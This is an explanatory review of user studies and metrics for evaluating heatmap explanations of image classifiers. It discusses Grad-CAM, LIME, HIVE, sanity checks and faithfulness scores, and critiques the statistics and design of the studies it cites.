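In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) tested their method, which divides an image into regions that follow its colours and shapes. AA, one of the rival methods, divides the image into rectangles regardless of what is in it. Twenty graduate students with a background in machine learning saw four heatmaps side by side for each of four images and ranked the heatmaps from most to least helpful for understanding the model's prediction. The researchers hid the names of the methods and varied the positions of the heatmaps.

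| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| AA | 6% | 3.24 |

The usual test for such data is the Friedman test. If the students had no shared preferences, every method would have a mean rank of about 2.5. The test measures how far the actual means are from that value:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

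Here $n$ is the number of rankings, $k$ is the number of methods, and $\bar R_j$ is the mean rank of method $j$. Rashid and colleagues report a chi-square of 19.56 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.0002. If the students had ranked at random, a value at least this large would occur in about two of every 10,000 studies.

The p-value does not show how much the students agreed. Kendall's W does, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone gives the same order):

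$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} = \frac{19.56}{20 \times 3} \approx 0.33$$

This calculation counts each student once. A W of 0.33 means that the average correlation between two students' rankings is only about 0.29. The students shared a tendency, but one student's ranking would be a poor guide to another's. The number of students matters, because with 200 students the same chi-square and p-value would correspond to a W of 0.03, which is almost no agreement.

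The correct sample size is the 20 students, not the 80 lists they produced, because four lists from one student are not independent. The published chi-square also appears to be based on the number of students. With 80 lists, the mean ranks in the table would give a chi-square of about 51 and a W of 0.21.

In pairwise follow-up comparisons, ShapBPT clearly beat AA (p = 0.00008), but its advantages over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the 5% level. Rashid and colleagues call these two results marginally significant and acknowledge that the study is small. They still conclude that users consistently find ShapBPT's explanations clearer, but the comparisons with Grad-CAM and LIME don't support a claim that strong. A method's ranking also depends on which methods it is compared with. In the *MorphoSHAP* study, ShapBPT came well behind the researchers' own method.

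Agreement also depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. Schneider asked 33 people, most of whom had only a basic knowledge of art history, to mark the parts of a painting that were relevant to a word, using seven paintings with two words each. They then ranked seven heatmap methods by how well each matched their markings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but it was low for "lustful", which has no obvious location. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest overall, and Grad-CAM was among the lowest. Some rankings were incomplete, and Schneider filled the gaps with statistical estimates to avoid losing 38% of the participants.

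This procedure gives people a clear standard for their rankings, but that standard is their own expectation. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. A heatmap that coloured only the right woman would have matched their marks less well than one that coloured the women they had mistaken for her.

### Rating sufficiency and trust

Bhusal and colleagues collected ratings and preferences from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They wanted to know whether a model's training affects how people see its heatmaps. They compared a model with ordinary training, a model with adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered slightly to make it fail, and a model with adversarial training plus a step that smooths the patterns inside the network. Each student rated 60 heatmaps, 20 from each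 model, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Sufficiency (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Bhusal and colleagues compared pairs of models using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Every comparison was significant, with p-values below one in ten billion, including the difference in trust between the two adversarially trained models, which was only 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

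The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis seems to treat several ratings from the same student as independent. For a test across all three models, the published figures imply about 840 degrees of freedom, but averaging each student's ratings for each model would leave at most 192. The gap of about one point between ordinary and adversarial training is so large that it would almost certainly still be significant in a stricter analysis.

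The ratings also measure how good students found each heatmap, not just which one they preferred. The smoothed heatmaps won the comparison easily, but their average sufficiency rating was 3.33, barely above the neutral point. Many students who chose them may have thought they were the best of a poor selection.

### Weaknesses and the replies to them

Bhusal and colleagues measured sufficiency and trust with one question each. Schuff and colleagues object to untested single questions because researchers cannot check the answer against others on the same subject, so they cannot tell how well it measures the feeling. Defenders can reply that single questions make large studies possible. Rating 60 heatmaps on two questions takes 120 answers, while the full satisfaction scale would take 480. Averaging over many heatmaps also reduces random error, but not error from people misunderstanding the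 question.

Asking more questions is useful only if people answer each one separately. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations of what would have to change for a different outcome. Across 30 scenarios, most of the ratings, including completeness and trust, rose and fell together. This may be because good explanations are good in several ways, or because people form one general impression and repeat it in every answer. The restaurant-review study suggests that careful scales can separate different feelings, because participants with heatmaps gave higher scores for predictability than those with bar charts but trusted the program less.

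Side-by-side comparison can also make a small difference look decisive. A heatmap with slight noise may seem fine until a cleaner one appears next to it, and most users will only see one kind. This sensitivity helps a designer who has to choose between two displays. Separate ratings, ideally from people who have seen only one kind of explanation, are a better way to find out whether users will be satisfied with the result.

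Participants may also guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Hiding the names of the methods helps, but a new method can still stand out. Students in the *ShapBPT* study said they liked its clear, crisp presentation, so its appearance may have affected their ratings more than its content did. Hoffman's eight raters worked or studied at his institute, which gave them another reason to rate as expected. The restaurant-review study largely avoided both the contrast between formats and the guessing, because each participant saw only one format.

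Questions about trust are the most troublesome, because people can give a high score to a persuasive heatmap whether or not the model deserves it. Bhusal and colleagues asked students to respond to the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the model with ordinary training, which was right about 90% of the time on both sets of test images. The two models they trusted more were right only about 80% of the time, although they did much better on images deliberately altered to fool them. The statement did not mention such images. In the original Grad-CAM study, by contrast, the workers favoured the more accurate network.

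Defenders can answer that the problem is the question. Bhusal and colleagues adapted theirs from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but in the original, users rate whether an explanation helps them judge when to trust the model and when not to. A heatmap that exposes a mistake could score well on that question and badly on the adapted one. Even the original measures only whether users feel able to judge, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend separately checking whether users' trust is appropriate.

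## The case for measuring what users can do with an explanation

A dermatologist whose trust in a model is appropriate accepts its correct diagnoses and rejects the wrong ones. Researchers can count how often she does so without asking how she feels about the heatmap. People want explanations to help them do things such as catch a model's mistakes or find out what it responds to, so a good explanation is one that helps them do this. But people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users preferred the system they performed worse with.

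Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when a system's requirements can't be fully stated and tested. Software that sorts letters by postcode doesn't need them, because its designers can state exactly what it should do and check that it does. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or fully define fair lending. Explanations are one way to find problems that the designers' tests missed. If they are used for this purpose, a study should check whether people find those problems.

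Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether a model was understandable. They accept this as a first check, but it cannot show which of two reasonable-looking methods is better, or whether a method that suits engineers also suits doctors.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the system do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers record whether the explanations help the doctors catch more errors. It is important to compare heatmaps with explanations written by people, because a heatmap that helps less than a colleague's note could be improved. These studies give the best evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

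A human-grounded evaluation uses a proxy task, which is simpler than the real one but should keep its essence. Lay people can do it, so researchers can recruit more participants and can control conditions such as time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim count choosing the better of two explanations as one such task, so their framework also allows for measuring preferences.

In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations without human participants. For example, they may measure how quickly the model's predicted probability falls as they delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, or when a method is too immature to test with people.

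The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the real task. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table could show which tasks call for similar explanations. Filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application, which is why most studies use proxy tasks.

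### What a high score means in each test

Assisted classification is the task closest to a doctor's work. A high score means the person and the model together usually reach the right answer. It does not show that the person understood the model, because someone who copies a good model also scores high.

*CoAX* treats forward simulation, the ability to predict a model's answers, as a prerequisite for working well with an AI system. A high score means that the person has found some rule that agrees with the model on the test items, but it may not be the rule the model uses. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some participants predicted a simulated AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. The paper treats prediction as evidence of understanding, but holds that no single ability captures all of it.

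Methods like LIME add a further complication because they explain a model by fitting a simpler one to it. Where the simpler model disagrees with the AI, a user who reads the explanation perfectly will predict the AI's answer incorrectly. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes users whose predictions match the AI from those whose predictions match the simpler model.

Changed-input tests measure whether people know which parts of an input the model's answer depends on. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, called counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output. In an easier version, they are told the change and predict its effect. Someone may know that the model will answer "melanoma" without knowing whether it would still do so with the left edge of the lesion covered.

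In the last kind of test, people try to spot a faulty model. A high score means they can tell whether a model is fit for use, even if they could not predict how it would classify any particular image.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test of this last kind comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

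The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

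Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The paper gives only these totals, but they limit how many students can have changed their minds in each direction. In the least favourable case, 15 students started to mention snow and two stopped, which still gives a p-value of about 0.002. For trust, the least favourable case is that ten students lost it and three gained it, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence for a change in what students noticed is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in trust.

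The experiment had no control group, so it isn't certain that LIME caused either change. The students may have noticed the snow unaided when they saw the same ten photographs and answered the same question a second time. The experiment also included only a bad model, so an explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have done just as well.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. The first relied on accidental clues such as authors' names, and was right 94.0% of the time on test messages from the same source but only 57.3% of the time on web pages from elsewhere. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowdworkers saw the words that had counted in each classifier's decisions and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They were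 good at picking the second, even though the first had the higher test score.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had crowdworkers improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This is a demanding test of usefulness, because an explanation that merely looked sensible would not have helped the workers identify which words to remove.

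### Predicting what happens when part of the image is hidden

Changed-input tests expose a limitation of single heatmaps, which cannot show that either of two spots on a lesion would have been enough for the model's answer. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces the structured attention graph, a display that can show this.

They divided each photograph into a grid of 49 squares and searched for small groups of squares that were enough for the model's answer on their own. A group $N$ qualifies if

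$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

and no smaller part of it does. Here $f_c(x)$ is the model's probability for category $c$ on the whole photograph, and $f_c(N)$ is its probability when everything outside the group is hidden. For 80% of photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. The paper reports an average of about two non-overlapping groups per photograph, but its own breakdown shows only one group for at least 79% of them, so photographs with several such groups may be less common than the average suggests.

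The graph shows up to three such groups. Below each group, it shows versions with one more square removed, then another, and gives the model's probability for every version. For instance, a user can see that the model still recognises a goldfinch from its head alone, and how far the probability drops without the square containing the beak.

In the user study, 60 students in three groups answered ten questions each. For each question, they saw a photograph with the model's answer and two copies of the photograph with different parts hidden. They chose the copy that the model was more likely to classify the same way as the original. They answered first without an explanation and then with one, which was a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a heatmap from another method, I-GOS.

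Students with the graph got 8.6 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. If each group had 20 students, neither heatmap score is reliably better than guessing. Students with heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while those with the graph were more confident when they were right.

The comparison could look unfair to the heatmaps because the graph showed the model's probabilities for partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same photograph. When a student clicked on one of the two copies, the interface also highlighted the relevant parts of the graph. Students may therefore have answered some questions correctly by looking up a near match. Shitole and colleagues tested 40 more students on reduced versions of the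 display. Scores fell without the highlighting but were still significantly higher than with either heatmap.

A supporter of performance tests would consider it fair to look things up in an explanation, since it is supposed to contain the information people need. But the study does not show that students could have answered questions about a new photograph. They also took longer with the graph, which would matter in a busy clinic.

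### HIVE

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed *HIVE* to compare very different explanations. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each. BagNet is a classifier that makes a heatmap of the evidence for each category, adds up the values in each heatmap and picks the category with the highest total, so its heatmaps are part of the calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches taken from training photographs. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons as a series of yes-or-no steps.

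A participant who knows what a goldfinch looks like can ignore the heatmap. Kim and colleagues therefore used photographs of 200 bird species, which few non-experts can tell apart, and showed participants the explanation for the model's choice without naming the species. They couldn't include a prediction-only condition, because a prediction without a name or an explanation contains no information, so they compared the results with guessing instead.

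In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they leaned towards believing it.

| Method (birds) | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

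Participants believed most of the correct predictions (left-hand column), which would look like a success on its own, but they also believed most of the wrong ones (right-hand column). With Grad-CAM, the two rates differed by only about five points. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have given participants 68% accuracy, even though they could hardly tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

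Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that people tend to believe a prediction when it comes with an explanation. The figures fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the study had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations. Some of the belief may have come from an assumption that computers are usually right. Either way, a study that recorded only how convincing people found the explanations would have missed the problem.

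In the distinction task, participants can't score well just by being inclined to believe explanations. They saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the model's answer was correct, participants picked it 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, which is when users most need help, accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

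Participants in the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies also guessed which of the four predictions the model had chosen, which is a form of forward simulation. When the model was wrong, those with Grad-CAM identified its choice 53.6% of the time, twice as often as they identified the right species. The heatmaps therefore helped them somewhat to identify the model's answer, but hardly helped them judge whether it was right. If a researcher had run only one of these tests, their opinion of Grad-CAM would have depended heavily on which one.

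Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 after the task, where 4 meant "good". The rating fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores, and several said they had done worse than they expected. They still valued the explanations, and would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses.

Kim and colleagues simplified some of the explanations to make the task manageable. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matching patches. With ProtoTree, which can take ten steps, they made only the last two decisions. Critics say that a study should measure the effects of complexity too, because real users would face all of it. But the simplification probably helped ProtoTree, so it is unlikely to explain ProtoTree's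 poor result.

### Learning to predict the model

That criticism comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their test also differs from HIVE in that they remove the explanation before participants answer, while HIVE keeps it on the screen.

Participants first studied five images with the model's answers. Depending on their group, they saw the answers alone, with heatmaps from one of six methods, or with an uninformative map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model. They then predicted the model's answers to seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times and could look back at the last five examples during each test, so that the result did not depend on memory.

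The utility score compares people who studied with heatmaps with people who studied without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer to a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ examples with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied the same $K$ examples without heatmaps. In one task, people who had studied five examples with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's answers, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps, so the score was 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. Colin and colleagues then combine the scores from the three rounds into one utility score using the area under the curve, which here is close to the average.

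The study used three tasks. The first repeated the husky-and-wolf problem with a biased model. The second involved two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The third involved kit foxes and red foxes, which a widely used network often confuses. In the table, an asterisk marks a score significantly better than the score without heatmaps.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
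|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The method called Saliency colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the model's score. SmoothGrad averages these maps over slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input also use pixel-level gradients.

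Heatmaps helped with both the wolves and the leaves, but the best method was different for each. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the feature the model responds to. A coarse Grad-CAM patch shows a snowy background well, but it is too blurred to show the veins or edge of a leaf, which pixel-level methods can show.

The utility scores for different tasks are not directly comparable because their maximums differ. People without heatmaps correctly predicted 75% of the answers about leaves, so the highest possible score was 1.33. For the wolves they predicted 62%, so the maximum was 1.62.

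No method helped with the foxes. Inattention probably wasn't the reason, because Colin and colleagues kept only participants who had passed a practice session on reading heatmaps, a quiz and three checks during the experiment. They argue that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not what it detected there. If the heatmaps for both kinds of fox highlight the ears, a participant still doesn't know which ear shape means "kit fox".

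To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories. Methods tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike, and all six had high similarity scores for the foxes. The researchers suggest that heatmaps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity. However, Integrated Gradients helped on the leaves even though its similarity score there, 0.411, was higher than any method's score on the foxes. The idea is plausible but unproven, since the study included only three tasks.

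Colin and colleagues also computed a common faithfulness score, which is based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels and doesn't involve people. They found that it was a poor guide to which methods helped participants. Similarly, in HIVE, scores that measure whether a heatmap falls on the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the model's predictions.

### When a high score misleads

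An explanation can leak the model's answer. If a heatmap were red whenever the model classified an image as "wolf" and blue whenever it chose "husky", participants who could see the heatmap would predict every answer correctly without learning anything about how the model works. This is why Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps for the test, as Hase and Bansal had done earlier with other kinds of data.

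Testing users without heatmaps measures what they have learned about the model in general, so it misses the benefit of a heatmap that helps only with the case at hand. A dermatologist will have a heatmap for every lesion, and she may care more about the patient in front of her than about how the model generally behaves. A test without heatmaps suits explanations meant to teach people about a model, while a test with the heatmap visible suits those meant to support single decisions, provided that researchers check for leaks.

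People can also score well by taking a shortcut. In assisted classification, they can copy the model's answer. In forward simulation, where that answer is hidden, they can name the animal and assume the model got it right. If the model is right 95% of the time, this strategy would predict 95% of its answers. For the wolves and foxes, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces the strategy's score to 50%. However, this makes the model unrealistic, since few people would use one that is wrong half the time.

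People can score high on an easy task, like naming the objects in *MorphoSHAP*, with almost any explanation. Hiding the category names, as in HIVE, or choosing leaves that non-experts cannot classify makes people depend on the explanation. A comparison group is still necessary to show how much the explanation helps. People who studied the leaves with SmoothGrad averaged 85%, but people without heatmaps reached 75%.

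The hardest problem to fix through study design is that the participants and tasks usually don't match those in real use. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers choosing among unnamed birds are far from real use, and that an ideal study would involve bird experts. An expert could connect a highlighted wing bar with knowledge of the species that a crowdworker lacks. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask whether the simplified task has kept what matters about the real one, such as the user's expertise and the time available. HIVE's participants spent about seven minutes on the Grad-CAM studies. That may be a fair imitation of a quick bedside decision, but a scientist looking for a flaw in a model could spend days.

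## The case that user studies cannot show whether an explanation is true to the model

A scientist looking for a flaw in a model needs heatmaps that reflect what the model computed. Critics of user studies argue that she cannot use ratings or task scores to check whether a heatmap does this.

Participants see a heatmap but not the calculation behind it. When researchers ask a participant in the skin trial whether the heatmap is good, she can compare it only with what she already knows, such as where the mark is and where she would look. Her approval shows that the heatmap matches her own reasons for choosing nevus, which may not be the model's.

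A method could therefore do best in a user study by showing people what they expect. For example, a program could find the main object in any photograph and colour it red without using the classifier at all. Its heatmaps would be tidy and well centred, and users would probably like them. A faithful method could get its worst ratings when the classifier is flawed, which is when the method is most needed. If the classifier relied on a surgeon's pen mark, a participant who didn't know about the flaw might think the faithful heatmap was broken.

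In an early paper on this problem, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), Bernease Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which aim to report what a model does, from persuasive ones, which suit the audience's preferences. She warns that researchers who tune explanations to please people may build people's biases into them.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on the evidence people mark as correct. They also rule out users' performance, because an explanation can help users for reasons unrelated to how the model works, as the coloured punctuation in their example would.

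Unlike ratings, performance tests catch some bad explanations. Colin and colleagues used a map of eye-catching regions as a control. The map resembles the imaginary program, and it did not help participants in any of the three tasks.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that needs no participants. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers replace the weights with random numbers, which erases that learning. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

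In the main version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues began with the layer nearest the output and worked backwards, randomising one more layer and making a new heatmap at each step. They compared the new heatmaps with the original by eye and with several similarity measures. One was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

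Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues changed the network's weights, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers. The latter two methods produce something like a line drawing of the object. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning anything, produces similar pictures. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

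Both human studies in the original Grad-CAM paper also showed participants Guided Grad-CAM pictures. The crowdworkers favoured the more accurate of two networks, so the pictures must have carried some information about the networks, perhaps from the lower layers. But their ratings could not have shown how little the pictures depended on the upper layers.

The test can rule out a method, but it can't show that a method is faithful. A method that drew new random noise each time would pass, because its maps would change at every step. Grad-CAM's success shows that its heatmaps depend on the network's weights, but not that they highlight the right places.

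### Explanations of known correctness

To find out how people respond to true and false explanations, researchers need to know which explanations are true. That is very hard to know for a real network, so *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* simulated the AI. Each item was a jagged line of 200 points, made by adding a peak or a valley 30 points long to a random line. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B, and the simulated AI always followed this rule.

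A heatmap coloured one stretch of the line. In the fully correct condition, it marked the added peak or valley. In the other conditions, the researchers moved it sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. The random line had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. They still had to work out what to look for in the coloured stretch, so the heatmap did not give away the answer.

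Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of explanation | AI's answers predicted | Described the AI's rule correctly | Said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | shown only in a chart |
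| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point loss at 85% to a two-point gain. The researchers could rule out a further loss of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. Accuracy probably had little room to fall because participants were already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

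Participants' scores were split in a way the averages do not show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others were near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers.

These results count against the strongest version of the critics' argument, because participants' performance varied with whether the explanation was true to the model. Participants had no prior idea of what should matter in a jagged line, and during practice they could check their guesses against the AI's answers.

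Ratings responded less than accuracy to the correctness of the explanations. Between 100% and 55% correctness, participants' lead over guessing fell by 87%, from 19 percentage points to 2.5, while the share who said they understood the AI fell by only 37%. Participants' ratings of five statements about the explanations had correlations with accuracy of 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, but most of the correlations were close to zero at lower levels of correctness. When explanations were poor, how well people felt they understood was therefore a weak guide to their own performance.

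The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help. The AI always followed the true rule, so a correct explanation was right about both the AI and the task. The plausibility argument matters most when the AI's rule differs from the true one, as with the pen mark. The paper proposes a follow-up study that would vary separately whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct.

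### Distorted and corrected heatmaps

In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found that Grad-CAM heatmaps shift as a photograph gets blurrier. In the blurred version of one photograph of a man with a fish, the heatmap for "fish" highlighted the man.

They trained a new network to choose the right category and also to produce a Grad-CAM heatmap like the one an ordinary network gives for the sharp photograph. In its basic form, training minimises

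$$L = L_y + \omega L_M$$

Here $L_y$ is the penalty for wrong categories, $L_M$ is the average squared difference between the two heatmaps, and $\omega$ sets the weight of $L_M$. The result is a corrected heatmap for a blurred photograph.

In the first user study, 32 crowdworkers marked the important parts of a sharp photograph, then rated how well three heatmaps represented its label. When the photograph shown was blurred, the heatmap made from the sharp version averaged 7.83 out of 10. Corrected heatmaps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the blur, and distorted ones averaged between 3.05 and 4.98.

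In the second study, 155 people each saw seven photographs, blurred or sharp, with the model's label and one heatmap. They assigned probabilities to ten possible labels. With weak blur, their most likely label was wrong 18.2% of the time with distorted heatmaps and 9.5% with corrected ones, and the probability they gave to the correct label rose from 75% to 83%. They also rated the corrected heatmaps as more helpful (1.56 compared with 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3). With strong blur, accuracy was about 80% and the type of heatmap made no clear difference, but the corrected heatmaps still got higher ratings (0.60 compared with −0.49).

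Zhang and colleagues call the corrected heatmaps more faithful, but they measure faithfulness by similarity to the heatmap for the sharp photograph. They acknowledge that the distorted heatmaps "truly reflect the model reasoning". If Grad-CAM is accurate for the ordinary network, the network's answer for the blurred photograph depended on pixels showing the man, so the heatmap that colours him is the faithful one. Participants gave such heatmaps the lowest ratings and gave the highest to heatmaps showing how the network had processed a different image from the one on the screen.

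The corrected heatmaps are harder to judge because they come from a different network. That network classified blurred photographs more accurately than the ordinary one, so it may have learned to use the fish, or training may have improved the heatmap more than the reasoning behind it. Covering the fish and checking the network's output would help to separate these possibilities, but asking people to rate the heatmap would not. Zhang and colleagues warn that similar training could be used to make an unfair model look fair.

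Participants' comments show that they were comparing the heatmaps with the photographs. One thought a distorted heatmap made a blurry picture clearer, then saw the sharp version and realised that the colour was in the wrong place. Another complained that a heatmap highlighted the wrong thing, until they saw a dog there in the sharp version. Both changed their opinion of the heatmap after learning more about the photograph, without learning anything new about the model.

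### User results and mathematical metrics

If people can't tell whether a heatmap is faithful, a mathematical metric might do better. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and mathematical metrics for the same three methods. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 categories, participants studied three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified that category correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

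| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
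| Share of heatmap inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

Deletion, insertion and monotonicity are all meant to measure faithfulness. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels, here by blacking them out. Insertion does the reverse, restoring those pixels to a blurred copy of the image and measuring how quickly the probability rises. Monotonicity is the correlation between the heatmap's values and the probability as the program adds pixels.

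The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. People with Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy better than the other two groups, but only by two or three points. They also made fewer wrong predictions about single photographs than people with LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics in the study, including two of the three that measure faithfulness.

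Guided backpropagation has a good deletion score, even though its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers. This makes it hard to treat the metrics as a true account of the model that users fail to see. The score may be good because blacking out an object's outline harms almost any classifier, so a map of outlines can do well without depending much on what this one learned. Blacking out pixels also creates pictures unlike those the network trained on, so a fall in probability may be partly caused by the black areas themselves.

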